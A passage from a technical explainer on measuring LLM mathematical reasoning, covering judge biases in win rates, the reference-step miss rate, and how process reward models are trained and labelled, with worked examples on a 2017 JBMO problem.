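Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments but reveals *f*. Suppose the base model wins 45 of 100 pairs in both orders, the tool-using version wins 25, and the verdict changes with the order on the other 30. Shi and colleagues count these reversals as ties, worth half a win each, which gives the base model 60%. Leaving them out gives 45 ÷ 70, or 64%. Neither percentage makes the 30 verdicts reliable, but reporting all three counts lets readers see how many there are.

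An "equal" option helps here too, because it can separate two cases that may look the same under forced choice. A judge who answers "equal" in both orders probably sees no difference between the solutions, while one who picks A both times probably has a position bias.

Position bias probably matters most when the two solutions are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one model won by a wide margin. Their method partly guarantees this result, because they measured the quality gap by win rate and counted reversals as ties. For example, a judge that is consistent on only 40% of pairs can't produce a win rate above 70% or below 30%. But they also cite earlier work that measured the gap with separate scores and found the same pattern. Two solutions by the same model, both with the right final answer, may often be close in quality.

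Training can reduce the bias as well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge for reaching the correct verdict and for reaching it in both orders. The survey also reports that including the word "more" or "less" in comparative maths problems pushed models towards answers that matched the word, even when the questions were logically equivalent.

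### Length and style

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no better. The simplest test is to pad an answer with redundant text and see whether the judge prefers the padded version. Another is to measure the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers.

Norman and colleagues found almost no effect. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They contrast this with much larger effects in studies from 2023. The result is encouraging, but it comes from chatbot questions and a single set of instructions, so it may not carry over to competition mathematics.

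One remedy is to adjust the win rate for length by fitting a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the difference in length, then estimating how often the base model would win if both solutions were equally long. For mathematical reasoning, this adjustment could remove part of what the win rate should measure. The six-step solution needs several lines to prove its bound, and a solution without those lines is shorter because it is incomplete. A padding test avoids this problem because it adds words without adding reasoning.

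Style is harder to separate from quality. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem directly in mathematics. The judges read pairs of solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and AQuA-RAT, a multiple-choice dataset, and had to say whether both final answers were right, both were wrong, or only one was right, and which. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

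The judges favoured the solutions of stronger models, even when those solutions were wrong. A judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model had the right answer, but was often below 20% when only the weaker model had it. The difference in ability between the two models explained more than three-quarters of the variation in accuracy on such pairs. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly.

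They also predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from simple features of the language, such as sequences of nouns, verbs and other word types. They conclude that judges largely ignore the reasoning. The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because style can correlate with correctness. A confused solution may contain odd sentence patterns, so these features would also partly predict the verdicts of a judge who read only for logic. The results for weaker models with right answers are better evidence, because the judges chose wrongly in those cases.

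The same study found that judges could reliably identify the better of two models overall, even though many of their verdicts on individual problems were wrong. Averages over hundreds of comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than single verdicts. But averaging more comparisons doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a bias against the way tool-using models write.

Recent work suggests that persuasive writing can still mislead LLM raters. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They had three LLM raters check answers to GSM8K problems from Tulu 3.1 8B at different stages of its training. When the raters had accepted a wrong answer before seeing the reasoning, they correctly rejected it 72% of the time after seeing the reasoning. This figure fell to 60% after the model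 went through preference training, which teaches it to write responses that people or other judges prefer. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing removed clues to the errors.

People had trouble too. In a test with 19 students and 40 MATH-500 problems, the students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. This small difference gives no sign that the justifications helped.

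Both tests involved one solution at a time and focused on right and wrong answers, so they don't measure how much style affects a win rate. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help the raters find errors, but in mathematics it helped to compare a solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem and add any inconsistencies to the explanation. This suggests giving a win-rate judge new information about the steps as well as telling it to ignore style.

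### Self-preference

A judge may also prefer its own writing, which is called *self-preference* or self-enhancement bias. Counting how often a judge picks its own solutions can't show this bias, because those solutions may be better.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) measures a judge's bias toward its own solutions by comparing its scores with trusted "gold" judgments of quality. If a judge picks its own solution in 70% of comparisons and the gold judgments favour that solution in 65%, only the 5-point difference suggests bias.

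Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own outputs, is easier to check in mathematics because a program can verify the final answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that on mathematics and coding tasks, stronger models preferred their own outputs mainly because those outputs were better. When both solutions reach the right answer, however, experts would need to judge the steps to show whether a model favors its own reasoning unfairly.

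Comparing a model with its tool-using version avoids the most obvious form of the bias. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the seven models in the study, but when it judged its own work, it had written both solutions. This pairing doesn't rule out a subtler form. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If GPT-5 finds a solution full of program output less predictable than ordinary mathematical prose, the base model could gain an advantage unrelated to its reasoning.

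The usual remedy is to use several judges from different companies. Shi and colleagues found that more than 80% of their judges agreed with each other on over half of the MT-Bench comparisons, and they recommend majority votes when a single judge isn't reliable enough. They also found that related models tend to agree. Three versions of GPT-4 chose the same winner in more than 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, so a panel with several GPT-4 models provides fewer independent judgments than it has judges.

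*UDA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, adjusts the judges' ratings to reduce disagreement between them. This can shrink a preference that only one judge has, but it can't correct one that they all share, such as a preference for confident prose, because the judges already agree.

### The pull of a right answer

A correct final answer can make the steps before it look better than they are. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses the term "fallacy-oversight bias" for a judge's failure to notice logical errors. Researchers could test for this bias in mathematics by removing an essential step from a sound solution, leaving the answer unchanged, and checking whether the judge prefers the original.

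Stephan and colleagues found signs of this problem in their maths results. Their four best judges were more than 95% accurate when both final answers were right and did worst when both were wrong, which suggests that they accepted solutions too easily. But the researchers defined a correct solution by its final answer, so a judge got full credit for accepting bad reasoning that led to a right answer, and the study can't show how often that happened.

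Comparing only solutions with right answers keeps the final answer from affecting which one wins, but it doesn't help the judge find flaws in the steps. If the judge overlooks the missing bound in the search solution, both solutions may get scores near zero, and the tie-break will then decide the comparison on clarity instead of rigour.

The reliability of a win rate depends partly on whether the judge can solve the problems itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected expert judgments of 1,200 responses to finance questions and to the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. They then showed LLM judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, in both orders, and counted a preference that changed with the order as a tie. Without a reference solution, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

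A judge can't fix this by writing its own reference. When GPT-4o did so, its agreement with the experts on questions it couldn't answer had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without tools, GPT-5 solved about two-thirds of the problems in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' benchmark. It probably solved a larger share of the problems that weaker models answered correctly, but some of its verdicts may still be on problems it couldn't solve.

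Krumdick and colleagues found that references written by experts helped every judge they tested. With these references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could give better judgments than GPT-4o gave without them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement rose from 0.46 with no reference to 0.69 with a human-written one, but fell to 0.21 with one that people had deliberately made wrong. References can also be wrong by accident. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, the researchers found 15 that were either wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

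Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had a step-by-step reference solution for every problem but left it out of the win-rate prompt. Including it would probably help GPT-5 detect a missing bound, but it might also lead GPT-5 to penalise a valid solution that uses a different method. The miss rate already depends on the same references, so if the win rate used them too, an error in one could distort both measures.

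## Miss rate: counting the reference steps a solution leaves out

The miss rate uses the step-by-step reference solutions that the win-rate judge never saw. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues again used GPT-5 as the judge.

### The procedure

1. The judge receives the problem, one solution and the reference solution.
2. It splits the reference into a numbered list of atomic steps. The prompt defines a step as the smallest self-contained claim or transformation that the proof needs to progress.
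3. It looks for each step in the solution. The wording can differ, and a step counts as present if the solution makes the same deduction or gives an "equivalent justification".
4. It lists the absent steps, with a one-line summary of each.

The miss rate is then:

miss rate = absent reference steps ÷ all reference steps

A lower rate is better. A solution with every reference step scores 0%, and one with none of them scores 100%.

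Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took the idea for the miss rate from research on factual accuracy in long texts. A biography of Marie Curie that leaves out her second Nobel Prize may contain no errors, but it is incomplete. Researchers measure completeness with *recall*, the share of the expected facts that a text includes. The miss rate is one minus recall, with reference steps as the expected facts. The analogy is imperfect because a different step can often replace a reference step in a proof, while no other fact can replace the second Nobel Prize in a biography of Curie.

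In detection theory, a miss rate describes the detector, so a scan that misses 5 of 100 tumours has a miss rate of 5%. Here it describes the solution. If the judge overlooks a step that the solution contains, the solution's miss rate will be too high.

### Other valid routes

The six-step solution to the problem about six consecutive integers can serve as the reference. Steps 2 to 4 compare the largest possible product with the smallest possible sum to show that n is at most 6. The search solution, which tries every n up to 1,000 by computer, contains steps 1, 5 and 6 in some form but nothing like steps 2 to 4, so its miss rate is 3/6, or 50%.

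A third solution goes as follows. There are 15 ways to choose the two numbers whose product is alone on its side of the equation, and 3 ways to pair the other four, which gives 45 quadratic equations in n. For example, n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+4) = (n+2)(n+5) simplifies to n² + n − 6 = 0, whose only positive root is 2. Solving all 45 shows that only three have a positive whole-number root, and those roots are 1, 2 and 6.

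This proof is complete and needs no bound on n. But it also lacks steps 2 to 4, so its miss rate is no better than the search solution's. A judge that requires the values from 1 to 6 to be checked one by one would mark step 5 as absent too, giving the valid proof a miss rate of 4/6, worse than that of the flawed search solution.

A more lenient judge could give the proof credit for step 4, because the list of roots implies that n is at most 6. The phrase "equivalent justification" in the prompt allows this, but the prompt doesn't specify whether a different argument for the whole result counts as equivalent to each step it replaces.

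Gemini 2.5 Flash's original solution came close to this proof. It solved the three equations with (n+4)(n+5) alone on one side, then switched to a script that tested values of n. If the script had solved the other 42 equations instead, the solution would have been a proof with much the same miss rate.

The problem comes from the 2017 Junior Balkan Mathematical Olympiad, and Art of Problem Solving's *2017 JBMO Problems/Problem 1* gives more than one solution. One starts from divisibility. Exactly two of the six numbers are multiples of 3, and they must be multiplied together, since otherwise exactly two of the three products would be multiples of 3 and the equation couldn't hold. A similar argument shows that each pair has one odd and one even number. Another solution uses only bounds. With the divisibility solution as the reference, the six-step proof would lose marks for leaving out two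 steps it doesn't need.

References can also have gaps. The bounding solution on the same page leaves its last case to the reader, with the advice to "simply use the method above". It also writes a² − 6a − 18 where the correct expression is a² − 3a − 18. A step that the reference leaves out can't count as missed, so an incomplete reference makes every solution look more complete.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the miss rate may penalise a solution too heavily when the reference doesn't cover its approach. They report average miss rates of roughly 39% to 57%, and some of those misses must come from valid methods that differ from the reference. This matters less if both versions of a model use such methods equally often. But access to a code interpreter probably changes which methods a model uses, because a computer can easily solve 45 equations that would be tedious to solve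 by hand. The tool-using version's miss rate could therefore rise without any loss of rigour.

### Allowing for more than one method

The most direct remedy is to collect several references and use the one that fits best. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, did this for questions that combine text and images, including mathematics. Their annotators listed the key steps needed to reach the answer and, when a problem had more than one method, gave every method they could find. GPT-4o looked for these steps in each response, and the researchers computed recall on the best-matching method. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) describes a similar score with three references per task. It calls the share of recovered steps "precision", although the formula is for recall.

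Suppose we add the 45-equation proof as a second reference with four steps: name the numbers, write the equations, solve them all, and list the sets. The proof's miss rate is then 0%. The search solution lacks the second and third of these steps, so its miss rate stays at 50%, and the measure correctly separates the two solutions.

Collecting enough references is difficult. None of the solutions on the Art of Problem Solving page solves all 45 equations, so even someone who used every solution there as a reference would have missed this one. Extra references also make scores harder to compare between problems, because a solution has more chances of a good match on a problem with five references than on one with a single reference.

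A second remedy is to describe what each step must achieve instead of how to achieve it. The reference for the example could require a solution to express the numbers in terms of n, rule out all but finitely many values of n, find the values that work, and list the sets. The search solution fails only the second requirement, so its miss rate is 1/4, while the 45-equation proof meets all four.

The lists of necessary assertions by Zheng and colleagues, which they call "reasoning skeletons", move in this direction. In one example a step asks the solver to "enumerate or derive" the possible combinations, which leaves the method open. Three human annotators scored solutions against these skeletons on a scale from 0 to 10:

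score = 7 × (matched steps ÷ skeleton steps) + 3 if the final answer is right − penalties

A step with an error doesn't count as matched. There are three penalties of up to 1 point each, for redundant writing, a serious error (larger if it comes early) and a lack of rigour.

If the six-step solution were the skeleton, the search solution would get 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 points, minus up to a point for rigour and a little for its error. The 45-equation proof would keep its 6.5 points and rank higher, but it would still lose 3.5 points for using a different method.

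Zheng and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge with the skeleton and with only the final answer. The judge's agreement with the human scores, measured by a weighted kappa where 1 is perfect, was 0.436 with the skeleton and 0.608 without it. The researchers suggest that the judge without the skeleton was better at recognising valid solutions that took another route. The lower kappa for the judge with the skeleton is striking because the human scores gave up to 7 of 10 points for matching the skeleton. The two judges also had different instructions, however, so the skeleton may not be the only cause.

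A third option is to write a new reference for each solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) had models correct students' solutions to word problems, and the corrected versions resembled the students' work much more closely than the official solutions did. A corrected version of the search solution might keep the script and add a bound on n, so it would differ only by the missing argument. This works only if the model makes the right correction. If it overlooks the gap, its reference will have the same gap, and the miss rate will be zero.

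### How finely to split the reference

The miss rate also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. The table shows four ways to split the same six-step reference and the search solution's miss rate under each.

| How the judge splits the reference | Steps | Absent | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Steps 2 to 4 merged into "show that n is at most 6" | 4 | 1 | 25% |
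| Step 5 split into six checks, one for each n | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Step 3 split into four steps and step 4 into three | 11 | 8 | 73% |

In the last row, step 3 is split into three expansions and a comparison, and step 4 into an inequality, its simplification and the conclusion. The search solution is the same in every row, but its miss rate rises when the part it lacks is split into more steps and falls when the part it contains is split.

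Asking for the smallest self-contained steps rules out the merged version, but it doesn't settle whether to expand the algebra or list the six checks. Research on factual accuracy has the same problem. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods of splitting biographies into claims for fact-checking. The number of claims and the accuracy scores both varied with the method, although the biographies were identical.

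The prompt used by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also adds noise. The judge sees one solution at a time and splits the reference into steps in the same response in which it checks the solution, so it may split the same reference differently for the base model's solution and the tool-using version's. Splitting each reference once and storing the list would prevent this, and a person could correct the list before anyone used it.

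### Weights and wrong steps

The miss rate counts every step equally. Leaving out "call the numbers n, n+1, …, n+5" raises the miss rate as much as leaving out the comparison in step 3, which is the main part of the proof. A competition's marking scheme avoids this by giving more points to harder steps, but somebody has to decide how many points each step gets.

Another approach takes the weights from the structure of the argument. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of 102 research tasks outside mathematics, gives credit for a conclusion only if the response also states everything that the conclusion depends on:

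credit for a step = (1 if the step is present, otherwise 0) × (the credits of all the steps it depends on)

In the example, step 6 is the claim that the list is complete, which depends on the bound in step 4 and the checks in step 5. The search solution has no step 4, so it loses credit for step 6 and keeps credit only for steps 1 and 5, which lowers its score from 3/6 to 2/6. The lower score describes the solution better, because without a bound the solution doesn't prove that the list is complete.

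Someone has to map the dependencies first, which seems feasible in mathematics. *DAG-Math* (2025) presents solutions as graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it uses. To check the links, the researchers turned the solutions to 50 problems into programs and compared each graph with the variables each line of code used. The two matched for 49. But taking dependencies into account makes the problem of valid alternatives worse. The 45-equation proof also lacks step 4, so it too loses credit for its correct and fully justified list.

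The miss rate also ignores anything that isn't in the reference. A solution could include all six steps, add the false claim that the product of any two of the numbers is even, and still have a miss rate of 0%. Jiang and colleagues cover such errors with a second measure, *precision*, which is the share of the model's own steps that are correct. A step can be correct without appearing in the reference. They combine the two measures into an F1 score:

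F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the search solution makes four statements and a judge rejects only the last statement, that the list is complete. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 is 0.60. The 45-equation proof, which is sound, has the same recall but 100% precision, so it now scores slightly higher, with an F1 of 0.67.

### Steps that experts leave out

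Mathematicians rarely write down every step. An expert might go straight from the inequality in step 4 to "so n ≤ 6", and few readers would object. A judge that splits the reference into the smallest possible steps could count several of them as missing.

In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), language models and human teaching assistants graded the same student proofs. The researchers sampled 30 submissions for one hard five-part problem from an undergraduate computer science course at a private US university. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every submission with the same rubric. The model also had the instructor's solution. Two copies of the model graded independently, and a third chose the better result.

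The graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 86.7% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. The gap was widest on the last part, where the two groups agreed with each other on 93.3% of submissions and the model agreed with each group on only 33.3%.

Mahinpei and colleagues then read the cases where the grades differed. The model often found real mistakes but graded them more harshly than the assistants did. It also gave lower grades when students skipped a few logical steps, even where the course allowed it, and sometimes when a student's approach differed a lot from the instructor's. Both tendencies would inflate a miss rate.

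The study covers one problem in one course, and o3-mini was a small model even in 2025. There were so few submissions that the uncertainty ranges for the overall figures overlap, though those for the last part do not. The model also chose grades rather than listing missing steps, so the result is only indirect evidence about miss-rate judges.

How much a solution may omit depends partly on what its writer was asked to do. In their grading guidelines for the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues count omitted heavy algebra as a fault, even when the solution outlines the method. They also tell graders to assume that a model that calls a step trivial can't prove it. This would be unfair to most human authors, but the models had clear instructions not to skip steps. Without such instructions, a short solution may reflect a model's prediction of what the reader wants.

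### Looking for gaps without a reference

Some researchers look for missing reasoning directly, so they don't have to choose a reference solution. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a grading prompt with two categories of fault. A "critical error", such as a false calculation, breaks the logic of the proof. A "justification gap" is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. The search solution has a justification gap because its list is complete but the solution doesn't prove that it is. The 45-equation proof has neither fault.

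*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a prompt that asks GPT-5.4 only whether a proof is complete. The instructions distinguish between skipping a step that follows easily and calling a step trivial when it isn't obvious. Such narrow questions may help, since Sheng and colleagues found that a single judge checking for every kind of flaw, unlike their specialised judges, agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions.

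A computer can also check for gaps. *ProofGap* (2026) takes written solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis and turns their steps into small formal statements to prove. If a step doesn't follow from what comes before it, no proof of the statement exists. But a failed attempt doesn't establish a gap, since the system may not have found a proof that exists.

Without a reference, an LLM judge has to work out which steps an argument needs. As with win rates, this is likely to work worst on problems the judge can't solve. A judge could first look for gaps without a reference, then use the reference to check whether it had overlooked any. It would then look more closely at steps that appear only in the reference instead of automatically counting their absence as a fault.

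### How reliably can a judge match steps?

The oldest of these methods didn't use an LLM judge. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of scores for step-by-step reasoning from Meta AI, compared steps by the similarity of their meaning. A small language model turns each step into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that steps with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, from −1 to 1. For each reference step, the method finds the most similar step in the solution and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The missing-step score is the lowest of these values:

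missing-step score = lowest value, over all reference steps, of (1 + highest cosine with any solution step) ÷ 2

Unlike the miss rate, a higher score is better, and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on the worst-matched step. Suppose the best matches for steps 2, 3 and 4 have cosines of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and the other three steps match well. The score is (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6. If the solution then added steps 2 and 4 but not step 3, its miss rate would fall from 3/6 to 1/6, but this score would still be 0.6.

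Similar wording is a poor test of logic, since "n ≤ 6" and "n ≥ 6" differ by only one symbol. Golovneva and colleagues tested their scores on reference solutions with deliberate errors and on language model solutions that experts had marked. The group of scores that includes the missing-step score reached an association of 0.94 with the deliberate errors on MATH problems, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.50 with the experts' marks on GSM8K word problems, depending on the embedding model. These figures are an optimistic and indirect guide to the missing-step score because they are the best results across several scores and error types, and come from versions that needed no reference. The researchers also found that a cutoff that worked on one dataset could fail on another.

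The score can still be useful for comparing methods on the same problems. In *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) lengthened GSM8K problems with narrative detail, which lowered models' accuracy, and then tested ways to recover it. They used the missing-step score and another ROSCOE score, which measures how well a solution uses the information in the question, and concluded that the improvement came mainly from better reasoning rather than better reading.

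LLM judges can recognise reworded steps more flexibly, but there is little evidence of their accuracy. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read a small set of suspicious solutions and manually checked the judge that selected their problems, but they report no test of whether GPT-5 split reference solutions into steps sensibly or matched those steps correctly.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an LLM judge a similar but narrower task. The judge receives a ready-made list of criteria for each maths problem, such as a derivation the solution should contain or an error it should avoid. It decides whether the solution meets each one and which step is relevant. A judge could do this well and still be bad at splitting a reference solution into steps, because this task doesn't require it to list the steps itself.

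To see what matching errors would do to a miss rate, suppose that a judge is wrong about a fraction *e* of the steps, and that its errors are equally likely for present and absent steps. If the true miss rate is *m*, then:

observed miss rate = m × (1 − e) + (1 − m) × e

If *e* were 10%, a solution that contains every reference step would have an expected miss rate of 10% instead of 0%. True rates of 40% and 45% would appear as 42% and 46%, so a difference of 5 percentage points would shrink to 4. Random errors of this kind reduce differences between models but don't create them, whereas a judge that is worse at recognising steps in solutions full of code could create a false difference.

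Researchers could measure these errors easily. They could delete known steps from a complete solution and check whether the judge lists exactly those steps, or score a reworded reference as a solution and check whether its miss rate stays at zero. They could also score a second human-written solution to the same problem. If experts' sound solutions typically have a miss rate of 30% because they use other methods, a model's miss rate of 45% is much less alarming than it looks.

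## Process reward models: how a solution gets its step scores

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution without comparing them to a reference solution. The step scores depend on the labels in the model's training data, and the solution's overall score also depends on the rule that combines them. Both the labels and the rule vary between studies, so similar scores may measure different things.

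### Inputs and outputs

A PRM scores each step using only the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. It outputs a number from 0 to 1, usually interpreted as the probability that the step is correct. For step 3 of the six-step proof about consecutive integers, the input would be the problem, steps 1 and 2, and the claim that the other two products sum to at least n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2).

Most PRMs are language models with small changes. The prompt in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) asks whether the current step is logically correct, and the score is the probability of the positive label word. If the two possible labels are "Yes" and "No", a common formula is:

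score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) replace the part of the model that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs the two probabilities directly. They also put a marker after every step and read a score at each marker, so they can score every step of the solution in one pass through the text.

### The training loss

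A PRM learns from solutions with labelled steps, where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which is small when the model gives the true label a high probability and grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong. For a step with label y and score p:

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

For a correct step, y is 1 and only the first term remains. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training loss is the sum or average of these losses over all labelled steps.

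Many researchers use labels only up to the first incorrect step. Gadetsky and colleagues explain that correctness can become ambiguous after that, since a later step may follow perfectly well from a false statement. Under this convention, the PRM's scores also give a probability for each possible position of the first error. For step 4, it is:

P(first error at step 4) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · (1 − p₄)

The total loss for a solution whose first error is at step 4 is the negative logarithm of this product.

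### Labels from people

The most direct way to label steps is to have people read them. The best-known collection of such labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It has about 800,000 step labels but, according to *ScalePRM* (2025), covers only about 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step of GPT-4's solutions as good, neutral or bad. Later researchers often reduced these to two labels.

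Human labels are meant to record whether each step is valid, but they are expensive, especially for harder mathematics. Most later papers have therefore tried to label steps automatically.

### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a language model called the completer continues the solution from that step several times, and a program checks the final answers. Each continuation is a *rollout*. The results give two kinds of label:

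soft label = rollouts with the right answer ÷ all rollouts

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout has the right answer, otherwise 0

This requires only problems with known answers. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight rollouts per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the number of rollouts by using a binary search to find the first error. If rollouts from the middle of a solution still reach the right answer, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of rollouts instead of 16.

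The weakness of this method is that rollouts measure the chance of eventual success, which can be high even after an invalid step. Suppose a solution to the consecutive-integers problem claims in step 3 that the other two products sum to at least n(n+2) + (n+1)(n+3), which is 2n² + 6n + 3. The claim is false, because another pairing gives 2n² + 6n + 2. The difference of 1 matters because the wrong bound gives n ≤ 5, which rules out the set {6, …, 11}.

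Suppose the completer finishes this solution eight times. In four rollouts, it relies on the wrong bound and lists only two sets. In the other four, it checks n = 6, which works, then corrects the bound and lists all three sets. The step's soft label is 4/8, or 0.5, and its hard label is 1, the same as for a perfect step, although its label for validity should be 0 because the bound is wrong.

Conversely, a valid step can wrongly get a 0 if the rest of the problem is so hard for the completer that all eight rollouts fail.

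More rollouts don't solve the problem. If 10% of rollouts from an invalid step repair the error, the step has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with four rollouts and an 81% chance with 16. A valid step in a very hard problem might also succeed 10% of the time, and more rollouts wouldn't distinguish the two. *Math-Shepherd* reports a related effect from a manual check of labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. Hard labels from its best completer were 86% accurate with four rollouts but became less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives.

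Rollouts can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning of their own, and a rollout label still counts them as successes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team had people check right-answer solutions by one of the team's 7-billion-parameter models. The share with flawed steps rose from 5.1% on grade-school problems to 43.4% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

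Soft labels also have sampling noise. If the true chance of success is 50%, eight rollouts will produce two or fewer successes about 14% of the time, giving a label of 0.25 or less. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a PRM to predict both the chance of success and how far to trust that prediction. This handles the noise, but the score still doesn't measure validity.

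In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to bring step scores closer to validity by measuring whether a step helps or harms. They divide the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and label the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If six of eight rollouts succeeded before the wrong bound and four after it, the ratio is 0.67 and the step correctly gets a 0. If one more rollout had repaired the error, the ratio would be 0.83 and the wrong step would be labeled correct.

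Gadetsky and colleagues note that researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that estimate whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. The second kind suits a search, which aims to find a promising partial solution and finish it. It is less suitable for judging a finished solution, because it estimates whether another attempt could have rescued the solution, while a reader wants to know whether the written argument holds.

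### Labels from an LLM judge

An LLM judge can label each step directly, as a human annotator would, without rollouts or, in principle, a known answer. *ScalePRM* describes a method that generates several independent verifications of each step and combines them into one label.

The labels then depend on the judge's ability and instructions. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, the judge must mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A valid but difficult calculation could therefore get the same label as a false one. In *ContextPRM* (2025), GPT-4o-mini relabelled this data under a standard that also penalised irrelevant steps and logical fallacies, and found a bad step in 24.67% of the solutions that the original labels had marked as entirely correct. Some of these were probably errors missed in the original labelling,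 and others probably resulted from the stricter standard.

### Comparing the three kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them in several ways. In one test, the PRM picked the best of eight solutions to a problem, and the researchers checked its final answer. Another test measured how well the PRM found the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench, where people have marked that step. The last column of the table covers only ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps.

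| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Accuracy, best of eight | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy on flawed solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| LLM judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 38.2% |

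The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the least training data. It also did best on harder olympiad problems, even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. Yet it was worse at choosing among eight solutions than the PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions. The researchers explain that the best-of-eight test measures only whether the final answer is right, however the solution reached it. A PRM that correctly gives a low score to a flawed solution with a right answer can therefore lose accuracy on this test. None of the four PRMs did as well as taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

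The two middle rows give the best evidence that a judge labels validity better than rollouts do, because only they compare labels on the same solutions. The human labels come from different problems and a different model's solutions, which may explain part of their advantage. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and a stronger judge might narrow the gap with human labels.

Rollouts were still useful for checking the judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels (46.3 against 46.5).

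On a larger dataset, hard and soft labels both gave an F1 of 40.2 before filtering. After the same kind of filtering, hard labels reached 66.5 and soft labels only 49.3. The researchers' explanation is that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the model should learn.

### Generative PRMs

An ordinary PRM gives its score immediately. A *generative PRM* first writes a critique of the step, then answers whether the step is correct. Its score is the probability that it answers "Yes". The version by Zhao and colleagues also writes and runs a short program to check the step. For the wrong bound above, a program could try n = 1, where the claimed minimum is 11 but another pairing gives 10.

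Because critiques vary, the model can write several for each step and average their scores. With this averaging, the 7-billion-parameter version did better on ProcessBench than an ordinary PRM with 72 billion parameters. It needed only 23,000 training examples. To make them, the researchers had another model write critiques and programs, then discarded about half of its output because the judge's labels conflicted with the rollout-based ones.

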